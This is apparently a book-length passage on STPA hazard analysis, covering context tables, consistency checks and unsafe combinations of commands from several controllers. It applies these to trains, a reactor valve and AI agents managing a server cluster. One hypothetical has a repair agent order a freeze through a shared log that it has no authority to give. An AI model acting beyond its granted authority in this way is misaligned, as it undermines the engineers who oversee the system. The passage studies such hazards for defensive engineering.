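Engineers met this problem before AI agents, in self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour or structure as conditions change. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, divide such a system into a managed system that does the work and a managing system that reconfigures it. They argue that most earlier hazard analyses looked only at the managed system and assumed the managing system would make changes correctly. Their version of STPA also treats the managing system as a set of controllers. On the cluster, "start a helper" would then be a command like any other, and the analyst could ask when giving it, withholding it or giving it late would be unsafe.

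Diemert and Weber build the diagram in stages. They begin with the managing system, the managed system, and the changes the first can make to the second. They then divide the managed system into controllers and processes and add outside influences. Next they add the probes that collect data for the managing system and the effectors that carry out its changes. They then split the managing system into parts that monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and that share a store of knowledge, which acts as their process model. Finally, they add whoever can change the managing system's goals. For the repair agent, this would include the developer who edits its configuration file.

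The diagram does not need a box for every helper. One of Diemert and Weber's test cases was DeltaIoT, a network of wireless sensor nodes that send reports to security staff. They drew one typical node and its connections to the nodes below it, rather than the whole network. An analyst could likewise draw one typical helper, with every command it might give and every order it must be able to receive. The helper's missing arrow for "freeze changes" would then be obvious.

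How closely the analyst has to examine a change depends on what anyone can establish about its safety in advance. Diemert and Weber distinguish four types:

| Type | What is known before the system runs | What the analyst must consider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The change does not affect safety-critical functions | Probes or effectors may still interfere with them |
| I | Every option in a fixed set is safe in all conditions | A defect may produce an option outside the set, or apply one incorrectly |
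| II | Each option in a fixed set is safe under certain conditions | Information about those conditions may be late, wrong or missing |
| III | There is no fixed set, or nobody can show in advance that its options are safe | As for type II, and goals may conflict or a safe fallback may come late or never |

Even a helper that only reads logs, which would be type 0, could slow down the system it observes. Diemert and Weber give a similar example, in which a probe makes so many network requests that a controller runs short of processor time. A helper that may restore an image only when no release is under way would be type II. A release could still start after the helper has checked, much as a newer plan overtook the slow Enactor at AWS. If the repair agent writes each helper's instructions itself, the change is type III.

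Diemert and Weber applied the method to a water heater of their own design and to two published systems, DeltaIoT and an unmanned underwater vehicle. They found 8 unsafe control actions for the heater, 29 for DeltaIoT and 45 for the vehicle. In one DeltaIoT scenario, interference prevents some nodes from sending data. The managing system cannot find a configuration that satisfies its conflicting goals, so it does nothing, and an incident occurs without the security staff learning of it. The hazard arises because the managing system withholds a command, and it can happen without any node breaking.

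These trials show that analysts can apply the method, but not that it finds more than ordinary STPA would. Diemert and Weber did not compare the two, and they say that different analysts might produce very different results. They also worked only at the design stage. They describe other methods that continue while the system runs, including conditional safety certificates, which a system combines to check whether its current set of parts meets an overall safety goal. They object that such methods generally start from fault trees or FMEA and so concentrate on component failures.

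The objection is reasonable, but agents that write instructions for their own helpers probably need both kinds of analysis. Under Diemert and Weber's definition, the system must assess type III changes while it runs, so an analysis at the design stage can only specify what that assessment must cover.

Another difficulty is that their diagram relies on separate parts for monitoring, analysis, planning and execution, and they caution that the method might not suit other designs. In an AI agent, one language model may do both the analysis and the planning, leaving no separate planner to examine. But ordinary software still carries out the tool call that starts a helper, so the analyst can draw that software as a separate box and require it to record each new controller.

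## Testing each command against the state of the system

The control structure shows who can give a command, but whether the command is safe depends on the state of the system at that moment. The repair agent normally fixes a service by restoring an image, but this may also overwrite the work of an engineer who is testing that service by hand. Analysts used to find such contexts by going through the four types of unsafe control action and noting whatever came to mind. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, proposes a more systematic procedure that produces a context table. The analyst lists the facts that could make a command dangerous, writes out every combination of them, and decides for each combination whether giving or withholding the command would lead to a hazard.

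### Choosing the variables

A variable in a context table is a fact that can take two or more values, such as a train's motion, which can be "moving" or "stopped". A context gives one value to each variable.

The variables come from the hazards. Thomas's main example is the automatic doors of a train, and he starts from three hazards. The doors may close on a person in the doorway (H-1), they may open while the train is moving or away from a station (H-2), or people may be unable to get out in an emergency (H-3). The four variables that matter for opening the doors are therefore the train's motion, its position, the state of the doorway, and whether there is an emergency.

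The values can be coarse, but together they have to cover every possibility. A train's speed is continuous, but for the door it only matters whether the speed is zero. "Emergency" stands for any condition that requires an evacuation, so fire, smoke and toxic gas don't need separate columns. "Open" and "closed" are not a complete set of values for a door, because it can also be half open.

Variables also make vague statements about timing more precise. An analyst might write that a space station's robotic arm must not capture a visiting vehicle "too early", but an engineer learns little from that. Thomas replaces it with a rule that the arm must not capture the vehicle while the vehicle's thrusters are on.

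For a complicated machine, the analyst can arrange the variables in levels. In proton therapy, one hazard is that the beam irradiates the wrong part of a patient. At the top level, the analyst needs only the area the machine is about to irradiate and the areas it must avoid. The area it is about to irradiate depends on the patient's position and the beam's target, and the patient's position depends on where the table is and how the patient lies on it. If the hospital later buys a different table, the analyst can use these links to find which parts of the analysis to redo.

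The analyst can also use the columns to check an existing design, because the controller's process model must include every one of them.

### Sixteen contexts for a train door

The number of contexts is the product of the number of values each variable can take. The train door has four variables with two values each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 contexts. Many contexts have the same answer for the same reason, so the analyst can merge them. For example, opening the doors while the train is moving is hazardous whatever the values of the other three variables, so one row can replace eight. An earlier report with the same title, written by Thomas (2012) for Sandia National Laboratories, uses only five rows to cover the cases in which the command is withheld. The table below adds the results for giving the command.

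| Train | Emergency | Position | Doorway | Contexts covered | "Open doors" given | "Open doors" withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Either | Either | 8 | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | Either | 4 | Hazardous only if late | Hazardous |
| Stopped | No | At platform | Person in it | 1 | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| Stopped | No | At platform | Clear | 1 | Not hazardous | Not hazardous |
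| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Either | 2 | Hazardous | Not hazardous |

The merged rows convert directly into requirements. The controller must open the doors when the train has stopped and there is an emergency, or when the train has stopped at a platform and a person is in the doorway. It must not open them while the train is moving, or when the train has stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency. In an emergency, the doors must also open within some number of seconds after the train stops.

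These rules settle 15 of the 16 contexts. The remaining one is an ordinary stop, with the train standing at a platform, the doorways clear and no emergency. Keeping the doors shut would annoy passengers but lead to none of the three hazards. Thomas therefore builds a parallel table for the system's goals, which requires the controller to open the doors in that context. If the go
als table required a command in a context where the hazard table prohibited it, the design would need to change.

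The door controller has three other commands: close the doors, stop opening them and stop closing them. Treating the "stop" commands separately lets the analyst check whether a movement could end too soon or go on too long. STPA's developers added "applied too long" to the method in 2011, after this procedure had revealed hazardous commands that nobody had found before.

### The formal definitions

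Thomas breaks the description of an unsafe control action into four elements, (SC, T, CA, Co), which stand for source controller, type, control action and context. The type is either "provided" or "not provided". An example is (door controller, provided, open doors, train is moving).

Such a group is valid if it meets nine conditions. In summary, the controller must belong to the system and be able to give the command, and the context must use variables relevant to the hazards, with permitted values and no variable repeated. The ninth condition is that giving or withholding the command in that context can cause one of the listed hazards.

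A computer can generate every group that meets the first eight conditions. For the door controller, four commands, two types and 16 contexts give 128 candidates. Engineers then apply the ninth condition by hand, because a complete model of the system rarely exists early in a project. Thomas describes this as trimming, since the engineers only have to remove harmless candidates, not think of new ones.

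Three functions turn what remains into requirements. HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if hazard H results when the controller provides the command in that context. HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if H results when the controller does not provide it. R(SC, CA, Co) is true if the design requires the controller to provide it. For every hazard, controller, command and context, R has to satisfy two rules, in which ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not":

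1. HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co)
2. HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

The first rule keeps a command out of the design wherever giving it is hazardous, and the second puts it in wherever withholding it is hazardous. If a command is hazardous both to give and to withhold in the same context, no R can satisfy both rules. A third rule detects this before anybody writes a requirement:

3. HP(H₁, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬HNP(H₂, SC, CA, Co)

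If H₁ and H₂ are different hazards, two safety goals conflict, and the engineers may be able to rank them. If they are the same hazard, Thomas calls this a fundamental design flaw, since neither choice avoids the hazard. Software can find both kinds of contradiction but can rarely resolve them, because the best solutions usually change the design.

### States in which no command is safe

The train-door table passes this check because in none of its rows is the command hazardous both when given and when withheld, but that result depends partly on how the analyst filled in the table. If a fire breaks out while the train is moving, opening the doors could throw people onto the track, and keeping them closed could trap people with the fire, which looks very much like H-3. Thomas discusses this context as an example of a conflict, yet his table for the withheld command marks every context with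 a moving train as "not hazardous".

The 2012 version states the assumption behind this choice, that passengers can escape into the next car. This is sensible if the train has connecting doors. If an operator later installed the same door controller on a train without them, the table would be wrong and the automatic check would still miss the error. Thomas advises analysts to record their reasons for the harmless rows as well as the dangerous ones, which seems likely to matter here. It would probably be safer to mark such a context as hazardous whether or not the command is given, let the check flag it, and only then write down the solution.

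Thomas applied the check to a nuclear power plant, analysing the valve on the steam line that leaves a steam generator, where water from the reactor transfers its heat. Closing the valve isolates the generator if one of its tubes ruptures, or if the steam line or the pipe that supplies the generator's water leaks. But it also cuts off a main route for heat to leave the reactor, so other systems must provide the cooling. A human operator and three control systems can all order the valve to close, and a priority module decides which order reaches it.

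The analysis used four variables, one for each of the three leaks and one for whether the other cooling systems were adequate. This again produced 16 contexts. In seven of them, there is at least one leak and the other cooling systems are inadequate, so closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses of the valve may not have covered these seven contexts.

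Thomas adopted a provisional answer for each, which he leaves to specialists to confirm or reject. If only the generator's tube has ruptured, the valve stays open to keep the reactor cool, although this contaminates the second cooling loop and leads to costly repairs. In the other six contexts, the valve closes. The plant's existing control designs did not account for the other cooling systems and could close the valve automatically after any rupture.

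In all seven contexts, the reactor could overheat whether the command is given or withheld. By his definition, these conflicts are therefore design flaws, and ranking the hazards cannot resolve them. The provisional answers may make the outcome less severe, but only a change to the plant, such as better backup cooling, would remove the contradiction.

### Control systems designed separately

The check covers one controller and one command at a time. If two companies each build a control system and a third installs both in the same car, each system can pass on its own and still interfere with the other. Placke (2014), in *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems*, extended the method to this situation. The analyst starts from the unsafe control actions already identified for each system and looks for ways the systems could conflict. In a first trial with three driver-assistance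 systems, Placke found conflicts that would have kept the systems from operating successfully on the road.

*Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA* (Placke, Thomas and Suo, 2015) gives Auto Hold, Engine Idle Stop and Adaptive Cruise Control as examples of systems that may interfere with each other. Auto Hold keeps the brakes on after the car stops, Engine Idle Stop turns the engine off while the car is stopped, and Adaptive Cruise Control keeps a set distance from the car ahead.

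An invented case shows how context tables could reveal such interference. A car is standing in a queue when the car ahead drives off. The cruise control's table requires acceleration in this context. If the designers of Auto Hold assumed that only the driver would set the car moving again, their table requires the brakes to stay on until the driver presses the accelerator. The engine may also be off. Each of the three tables is consistent on its own, but an analyst who looks up this context in all of them will see that the cruise control has to accelerate the car while Auto Hold keeps the brakes on.

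This comparison works only if the tables describe the context in the same terms. One supplier may count a car as stopped when its wheels stand still, and another when its speed drops below walking pace. A car creeping forward below walking pace would then fall in different rows of the two tables, and the analyst would have to split "stopped" into "stationary" and "moving below walking pace" before comparing them.

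The number of joint contexts is another obstacle. Two systems with 16 contexts each have up to 256 joint contexts if they share no variables, and three have up to 4,096. Placke and colleagues say their approach finds potentially unsafe combinations without listing or analysing every scenario, and therefore scales to large systems with many controllers. A case study with a few driver-assistance systems gives only limited support for the claim that it scales.

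Mobile networks have a similar problem with control programs from different developers. O-RAN, a set of specifications for networks that combine equipment from several suppliers, lets operators install small control programs called xApps that adjust the radio network while it runs. Network engineers distinguish three kinds of conflict between these programs. The last column applies them to the server cluster.

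| Kind of conflict | What happens | Example in a mobile network | Example on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two programs request different values for the same setting | Two programs choose different transmission powers for one cell | Two agents set different images on geo |
| Indirect | Two programs change different settings that affect the same thing | One tilts an antenna and another changes the threshold for handing phones to the next cell, and both shift the boundary between cells | One agent removes servers while another takes a faulty one out of service, and both reduce capacity |
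| Implicit | One program's pursuit of its goal harms another's, with no obvious link between their settings | A program that protects the connection speed of some users causes extra handovers, which another program is trying to reduce | An agent that collects logs slows the cluster, and another agent mistakes the delay for a fault |

A direct conflict is the easiest to find, because software can compare two requests for the same setting before carrying out either. To find an indirect conflict, somebody has to know that two different settings affect the same quantity, and that quantity needs a column in both programs' context tables. An implicit conflict may involve a variable that no designer thought to include, so comparing the existing tables may not reveal it.

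The bad canary was probably closest to an indirect conflict. The release agent created one deployment and the repair agent changed others, but both actions affected whether the canary would match a healthy version of geo.

### Two commands on the cluster

A small context table for the canary can include both "set image" and "freeze changes". "Freeze changes" can be entered as it is, but "set image" takes a target and an image, and listing every possible image would make the table too long to use. Thomas recommends reducing a command to the details that determine whether it is hazardous, and adding a destination if a controller can send the same command to several places. Here the command becomes "the repair agent sets the known good image on the canary".

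Suppose the analyst has named two hazards. C-1 is that a deployment with a faulty image is open to users or to the next release. C-2 is that a deployment changes while an engineer is working on it by hand. These hazards give two variables with two values each, and so four contexts. A dash means the choice leads to neither hazard.

| Canary's image | Engineer working on the canary | "Set image" given | "Set image" withheld | "Freeze changes" given | "Freeze changes" withheld |
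|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | – | – | – | – |
| Faulty | No | – | C-1 | C-1 | – |
| Good | Yes | C-2 | – | – | C-2 |
| Faulty | Yes | C-2 | C-1 | C-1 | C-2 |

The second row matches the end of the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, when the canary was on the bad image and the repair agent left it there. The row leads to a requirement that the repair agent correct a faulty canary, so the agent needs to know which image each new canary is running. A freeze would stop the repair, so it is not automatically the cautious choice.

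The last row fails the consistency check for both commands. A worst-case analysis cannot count on another controller to prevent the hazard, so it cannot assume that the engineer will fix the image while she is working on the canary; she may only be examining it.

As with the train, the solution is to change something other than the command that caused the conflict. The company could block all releases to the canary from the moment the engineer starts work on it. Neither users nor the next release could then use the faulty image, so C-1 would no longer arise and she could freeze the agents safely. The block would have to stay in place after the freeze until somebody had checked the image. Otherwise, C-1 would return as soon as she finished.

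A table for "create canary" would also have caught the earlier mistake. If it had a column for whether geo's image is faulty, the row for a faulty image would show that copying it is hazardous. The table does not show why the release agent would copy the image anyway, which depends on how the agent's beliefs go out of date. This method also tests each command separately, so finding commands that are dangerous only in combination requires another step.

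### Where the tables break down

A context table can be complete only for the variables in its columns. Thomas acknowledges that the method relies on the analyst to find the right variables, but argues that every method does and that it is better to do so openly. If the reactor valve's analyst had left out the state of the other cooling systems and assumed that they worked, eight contexts would have remained. The valve would close after any leak and stay open otherwise, and the consistency check would pass because all seven contradictions depend on the missing variable. Similarly, the cluster's table has no contradictions if the analyst forgets that engineers sometimes work by hand. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the requirements are consistent.

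For the same reason, it is not always enough for engineers to trim the computer's list. The list contains every hazardous command that the chosen variables can describe, but it omits any that depend on a variable nobody chose.

Each added variable with two values doubles the number of rows in the table. When Thomas replaces the train door's four general variables with readings from individual sensors, the table has ten context columns with two values each, which makes 1,024 rows. He says it would be unreasonable to ask engineers to read such a table. Instead, they review the small table of general variables and a separate description of how the sensor readings determine each one. Software combines the two and simplifies the result into requirements that people can check.

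Engineers can also use rules to fill in a large table. For the valve, one rule could mark closing as hazardous whenever the other cooling systems are inadequate, which covers eight rows. Software then checks for rows that no rule covers and for rules that contradict each other. Thomas reports that this has worked for tables with hundreds of rows. It saves a lot of effort, but a mistaken rule causes an error in every row it covers.

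The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* list applications of the formal method to a radiation therapy machine, an unmanned cargo spacecraft and an oil pipeline's emergency shutdown system, among others. Machines like these give a limited set of commands, and engineers can usually define the relevant states by measurements. An AI agent may give an open-ended range of commands, and the states relevant to them may be hard to define by measurements.

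If an agent can type any command into a server's command line, nobody can list all the commands it might give. The analyst can group them by effect, so that everything that changes an image counts as "set image", but one line may fall into several groups if, for example, it changes an image, deletes a file and restarts a service.

The agent's goal may be just as hard to divide into states. The repair agent, for example, had to judge whether the canary was an "affected" deployment. The table could have an "affected" column with the values "yes" and "no", like the "emergency" column for the train. But the train's designers can specify which sensor readings count as an emergency, whereas the repair agent's language model determines what counts as affected each time it reads the state of the cluster. Even if the table requires the right action for an affected deployment, the agent can still put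 the canary in the wrong row.

For some variables, the company can have ordinary software make this decision instead of the model. The software could compare each deployment's image with a list of known faulty images and give the agent the result, or block the release if its image is on the list. The variable would then have a fixed definition that engineers can test. Such a definition is much harder to write for an instruction such as "keep the service healthy", because the people who wrote the instruction may disagree about which states count as healthy.

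## Finding unsafe combinations of commands

A context table tests one controller's command at a time, but at Überlingen the safety of each order to descend depended on the other order. The table below covers only whether each aircraft descended, and assumes that neither would have flown differently in response to the other aircraft.

| Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stays level | Stays level | They are on course to collide |
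| Descends | Stays level | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |
| Stays level | Descends | The Boeing passes about 1,100 feet below |
| Descends | Descends | They collide at 34,890 feet |

The order to the Tupolev prevents a collision if the Boeing stays level and causes one if the Boeing descends. The same is true of the order to the Boeing, with the aircraft reversed. Any rule that considers only one of the orders will therefore be wrong in at least one of the four rows.

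STPA-Teaming, Kopeikin's extension of STPA, therefore examines all the controllers' commands together to find unsafe combinations of control actions (UCCAs). These are sets of commands, given or withheld by several controllers, that together lead to a hazard.

Ordinary STPA can describe the same danger by treating one command as context for the other. "The air traffic controller orders the Tupolev to descend while TCAS orders the Boeing to descend" is a well-formed unsafe control action. But the analyst must first realise that the TCAS order belongs in the context, and someone analysing an air traffic control room might not think of a computer aboard an aircraft. STPA-Teaming lists the combinations before anyone decides which of them matter.

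### Commands given or withheld

Kopeikin and colleagues turn STPA's four types of unsafe control action into two families of combinations. One covers commands that controllers give or withhold, and the other covers the order in which commands start and end.

For the first family, suppose that controllers c₁ and c₂ can each give commands u₁ and u₂. Each controller gives neither command, only u₂, only u₁, or both, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 rows. The second row, for example, becomes a sentence with a blank for the context: "c₁ does not provide u₁ or u₂, and c₂ does not provide u₁ but provides u₂, when … [H]". The analyst fills in the conditions under which this combination leads to hazard H, or discards the row if there are none.

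If each of n controllers can give or withhold each of m commands, there are nm binary choices and so 2ⁿᵐ rows, one for each combination of commands. Three controllers with three commands each produce 512 rows, and four controllers with four commands each produce 65,536. If the context also has two variables with two values each, as the canary's did, the analyst has four times as many cases to judge.

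The formula assumes that every controller can give every command, which is rarely true. On the cluster, three controllers can set an image, one can create a canary, two can order a freeze and one can approve a release. That makes seven controller-command pairs instead of 16, so there are 2⁷, or 128, rows. This count is correct only if the authority table is accurate. If the two agents share an account that lets the repair agent create canaries too, there are eight pairs and 256 rows. If the repair agent then starts 30 helpers that can each set an image, there are 38 pairs and about 275 billion rows.

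### Sixteen rows for the repair agent and the engineer

A table combining the commands of the repair agent and the on-call engineer is small enough to fill in by hand. It uses the commands and hazards from the canary's context table. Hazard C-1 is a faulty image open to users or the next release, and C-2 is a change to a deployment while an engineer is working on it. A freeze stops both agents but not the engineer.

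In half the rows, the repair agent orders a freeze, which it has no authority to do. The table includes these rows because the agent could write "freeze changes" in the shared log, and the release agent might treat the entry as an order. For simplicity, we assume that such a freeze works as well as the engineer's.

| Row | Repair agent gives | Engineer gives | Hazardous if the canary's image is faulty | Hazardous if the engineer is working on the canary |
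|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | Neither | C-1 | C-2 |
| 2 | Neither | Freeze | C-1 | – |
| 3 | Neither | Set image | – | C-2 |
| 4 | Neither | Both | – | – |
| 5 | Freeze | Neither | C-1 | – |
| 6 | Freeze | Freeze | C-1 | – |
| 7 | Freeze | Set image | – | – |
| 8 | Freeze | Both | – | – |
| 9 | Set image | Neither | – | C-2 |
| 10 | Set image | Freeze | C-1 if the freeze comes first | C-2 if the freeze comes second |
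| 11 | Set image | Set image | – | C-2 |
| 12 | Set image | Both | – | C-2 if the freeze comes second |
| 13 | Both | Neither | C-1 if the freeze comes first | C-2 if the freeze comes second |
| 14 | Both | Freeze | C-1 if a freeze comes first | C-2 if both freezes come later |
| 15 | Both | Set image | – | C-2 if the freeze comes second |
| 16 | Both | Both | – | C-2 if both freezes come later |

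In row 3, the engineer installs the good image herself and the repair agent does nothing. This combination can be unsafe because no freeze is in force, so the release agent can change the canary while she works.

Thirteen of the 16 rows are hazardous in at least one context, but that count overstates the danger. Row 9, for example, is an ordinary successful repair in which the agent fixes the canary and the engineer isn't needed. It is dangerous only if she is working on the canary at the time. The context attached to each row is therefore more useful than the number of hazardous rows.

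The joint table is also useful for finding safe combinations. When the canary's image was faulty and the engineer was working on it, both commands failed the consistency check. Three rows of the table avoid both hazards in this context. Rows 7 and 8 depend on a freeze that the repair agent has no right to order. That leaves only row 4, in which the engineer freezes the agents and installs the good image herself.

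The earlier analysis could not reach this answer because it could not assume that another controller would prevent a hazard. The joint table allows that assumption, but only by making it a requirement on the engineer, which the company then has to enforce. If she needs the faulty image in place to diagnose it, however, the requirement in row 4 defeats the purpose of her work, and blocking releases to the canary is still the better solution.

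### Where problems of authority appear in the rows

Kopeikin designed the procedure to cover gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches of authority. The rows for the cluster show how the procedure can find each one without a separate search.

A gap appears as a row in which nobody gives a required command. In row 1 the image is faulty and neither controller repairs it, perhaps because each expects the other to. The joint table also shows that the repair agent may safely withhold the command in row 3, where the engineer gives it. A table for a single controller would mark "set image withheld" as hazardous without showing this exception.

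Overlaps are the rows in which both controllers give the same command, or commands that interfere with each other. In row 11, both set the image. This is harmless if both install the good image and neither is doing anything else with the canary, but the repair agent may overwrite the engineer's work during a test.

For a transfer of authority, the analyst needs a table that includes both the outgoing and the incoming controller. Suppose one engineer orders a freeze, another takes over her shift, and either can give the command to lift it. If neither does, the repair agent stays frozen and faulty images stay in place (C-1). If the first engineer lifts the freeze as she leaves, the agents can change a deployment that the second engineer is still working on (C-2).

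A mismatch between who gives a command and who is responsible for its result is harder to see in the rows, because they don't record who is responsible. In row 5, the repair agent freezes changes through the shared log, but the engineer is responsible for restarting repairs and may not know about the freeze. Row 2 has the same hazard in the same context, but the engineer ordered the freeze herself. An analyst who compares only the hazards would treat the two rows as equivalent. It helps to note beside each command who is responsible for its outcome, and to recheck every row where someone else gives the command.

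### Merging rows

A table with billions of rows is useless to a person, and processing it by computer would not help much if somebody still had to judge each row. Kopeikin manages the table's growth with an algorithm that uses abstraction and automates part of the search. Abstraction here means leaving out a detail, such as which controller gave a command, and restoring it only where it changes the answer.

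The engineer and the repair agent illustrate the principle, although the steps below are a simplified version for the cluster and not Kopeikin's own. The analyst first asks only whether anybody gives each command. With two commands, this gives four rows, however many controllers there are.

| Somebody sets the image | Somebody orders a freeze | Rows of the full table | Is one answer enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
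| No | No | 1 | Yes: C-1 if the image is faulty, C-2 if the engineer is working |
| No | Yes | 2, 5, 6 | Yes: C-1 if the image is faulty |
| Yes | No | 3, 9, 11 | Yes: C-2 if the engineer is working |
| Yes | Yes | 4, 7, 8, 10, 12–16 | No: it depends on who sets the image, and when |

Three of the four rows need no further work on these two hazards. The analyst needs to split the last one, because the engineer can set the image safely while she works on the canary and the repair agent cannot. The analyst can also remove impossible rows at this point. If the company makes the release agent ignore orders in the shared log, the repair agent cannot freeze anything, and only rows 4, 10 and 12 are left to judge.

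With two controllers, this saves little, because the analyst answers seven questions (four general and three detailed) and the full table has only eight possible rows. But with the repair agent, 30 helpers and the engineer, 32 controllers can set an image and one can order a freeze, so the full table has 2³³ rows, or about 8.6 billion. If the analyst treats the repair agent and its helpers as a single controller, there are still only seven questions.

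That simplification hides differences within the group. Two helpers might install different images on the same deployment, but a table that treats the group as one controller cannot show this conflict. A freeze might also reach the repair agent but not its helpers, whereas the merged table can only show the whole group obeying or not obeying. Before merging the helpers, the analyst has to decide whether such differences could matter and, if so, keep at least two helpers as separate controllers.

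Removing rows carries a similar risk. As with the authority table, the analyst should go by the permissions that the cluster enforces. If the cluster would let the agent give a command that it has been instructed not to give, the row should stay.

A program can write out the rows, remove those that the permissions rule out and merge those with the same answer, but somebody who knows the system still has to say when each remaining combination would be hazardous. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives an idea of how far an outsider would get. It applies three systems-safety methods to an AI coding agent that a frontier lab (a company developing the most advanced AI models) uses internally. A definitive risk assessment would take operational data that is not public, so the paper instead uses each method to find where the available information runs out and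 specifies what the lab would have to disclose for the analysis to continue. For a table of combinations, the information would probably run out early, because an outsider with a list of commands could generate every row but would have to guess at many of the contexts.

### Which command starts or ends first

Several rows of the full table have no definite answer because the result depends on timing. In row 10, the repair agent sets the image and the engineer orders a freeze. If the freeze comes first, it stops the repair, but if it comes second, it may be too late to protect her work.

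The second family of combinations covers such cases. Kopeikin and colleagues write S(u) for the start of a command u and E(u) for its end. A combination takes the form "c₁ starts u₁ before c₂ ends u₂ when … [H]". An event from one command can be paired with an event from the other in four ways: start with start, start with end, end with start, and end with end. Either event in a pair can come first, so there are eight orderings.

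In the cluster, suppose the repair agent's command is to repair several deployments. The command starts when the agent changes the first image and ends when it has changed the last. The engineer's freeze starts when she orders it and ends when somebody lifts it.

| Ordering | Example of a context that makes it hazardous |
|---|---|
| Repair starts before freeze starts | The engineer is already working on one of the deployments (C-2) |
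| Repair starts before freeze ends | The freeze did not reach the agent, and the engineer is still working (C-2) |
| Repair ends before freeze starts | The engineer was working on one of the deployments during the repair (C-2) |
| Repair ends before freeze ends | Another deployment turns out to be faulty, and nobody lifts the freeze (C-1) |
| Freeze starts before repair starts | The deployments are faulty and open to the next release (C-1) |
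| Freeze starts before repair ends | Some deployments still have the faulty image (C-1) |
| Freeze ends before repair starts | A release goes out in between (C-1) |
| Freeze ends before repair ends | Somebody lifted the freeze while the engineer was still working (C-2) |

The sixth row adds a case that is difficult to express with "given" and "withheld". Both controllers give their commands, but the freeze stops the repair agent partway through its work. If the deployments have to run matching versions to communicate, this partly repaired state could be worse than either the old one or the fully repaired one.

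The eight orderings overlap. If the repair ends before the freeze starts, for example, the first four rows are all true. Two commands that each have a start and an end can follow only six different timelines, and each timeline satisfies exactly four of the orderings. An analyst who finds the same hazard in several rows may therefore have found one problem several times. It can be easier to draw the six timelines and check each against the contexts.

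A list that pairs two different commands also leaves out the important case where two controllers give the same command. In the AWS outage, the slow Enactor started applying its plan first and finished last. To cover this, the analyst has to add the orderings of "apply plan" by one Enactor against "apply plan" by another. On the cluster, seven controller-command pairs produce 18 pairings between different controllers. With eight orderings each, that makes 144 rows, including the cases where two controllers set the same image. This number grows much more slowly than the first family because each ordering compares only two commands, but a hazard that needs three commands in a particular sequence would not have a row of its own.

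Some delays that look like one controller's fault are easier to understand as orderings. Kopeikin and colleagues describe a drone fleet in which a program, the fleet controller, proposes a course of action and a human operator approves it. An ordinary STPA finds that the operator may approve a proposal too late for it to serve the mission. In their example, this happens because the fleet controller updates its proposal so often that the operator never finishes reviewing. As an ordering, this would read "the fleet controller starts a new proposal before the operator ends the review of the last one". That description suggests limiting how often the program may update its proposal, rather than making the operator faster, as the first description suggests.

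### The canary as an ordering

In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the release agent created the canary shortly before the repair agent restored geo's image. The order of those two commands does not decide the outcome, so it does not define the unsafe combination.

| Order of the commands | What the later agent knew, or what the earlier one missed | Canary's image at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Create canary, then repair geo | The repair agent listed the deployments after the canary existed | Good |
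| Create canary, then repair geo | The repair agent listed the deployments before the canary existed | Faulty |
| Repair geo, then create canary | The release agent read geo's image after the repair | Good |
| Repair geo, then create canary | The release agent read geo's image before the repair | Faulty |

The second row shows what happened in the experiment. The fourth did not happen, but it would leave the cluster in the same state unless the repair agent's closing check caught the problem. In both cases, the outcome depends on a read, which the orderings omit because they cover only the starts and ends of commands.

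The analyst can handle this by counting the read as the start of the command that relies on it. "Create canary" then starts when the release agent reads geo's image and ends when the canary exists. The repair starts when the repair agent lists the deployments and ends when it has restored the last image. In the first and third rows, one command ends before the other starts, while in the second and fourth they overlap.

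With these starting points, the combination is: "The release agent starts 'create canary' before the repair agent ends 'set image', when geo's image is faulty and the repair has already started [C-1]." The context has to include "the repair has already started" because the sentence would otherwise also cover the safe case in which the release agent finishes before the repair agent looks at anything.

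The sentence still covers some harmless runs. For example, if the repair agent fixes geo before the other two deployments, the release agent can read the good image during the repair. STPA allows such false alarms because it is a worst-case analysis. But a rule that prohibited every overlap would make the agents wait for each other unnecessarily, which a company that runs several agents to save time would not want.

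When the analyst considers a command to have started therefore matters a good deal. If an engineer takes "create canary" to start when the cluster receives the request, the command lasts a fraction of a second and hardly ever overlaps with anything. For an agent, the command in effect starts when it reads the information it will act on, and a language model may take a while to act after reading. In the experiment it took 1.6 seconds. An agent that reads a value at the beginning of a long task and uses it at the end could leave a gap of minutes or hours.

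### A pilot and an uncrewed wingman

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, an arrangement the military calls manned-unmanned teaming. Robertson (2019) had already applied ordinary STPA to this kind of team in *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*. The United States Air Force Research Laboratory hoped to develop an autonomous wingman, an aircraft that would accompany and support a fighter pilot. It could carry out manoeuvres that a crewed fighter cannot, take over tedious work such as searching and monitoring, and keep people out of an enemy's range.

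Robertson says such teams were still rare mainly because of doubts about safety and security. Part of the security concern is that imagery and messages cross several networks, and an enemy who gained access to them could make the mission fail and prepare a counterattack. Robertson chose STPA because earlier safety and security studies of autonomous aircraft had focused on reliability.

When Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to the case, it produced causal factors that were missing from a past hazard analysis of the same system, presumably Robertson's. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the pilot and the wingman can each leave the formation to follow a target. If both leave, nobody watches the area they were guarding, and if neither does, they lose the target. An analyst who considers the pilot's commands first and then the wingman's could judge "follow the target" reasonable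 for each of them. The table of combinations has separate rows for both giving the command and neither giving it, so the analyst has to examine each case.

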